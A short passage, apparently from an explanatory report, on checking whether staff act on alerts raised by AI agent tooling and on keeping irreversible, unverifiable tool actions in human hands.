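The tests of Atomix, Cordon, and He and Yu's design measured software, so they don't show whether people would read such messages and act on them. A firm can measure this by tracking how often an alert leads its owner to act, such as by issuing a refund. If Maria closes nearly every alert without acting, the threshold is too low or a tool needs fixing. The firm can also occasionally add a test record to see whether she notices it.

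Clearer messages won't be enough for a tool that takes irreversible actions, often times out, accepts no idempotency key and offers no way to check afterwards whether the action happened. The firm would do better to replace the tool, or to let the agent prepare the action and have a person carry it out.
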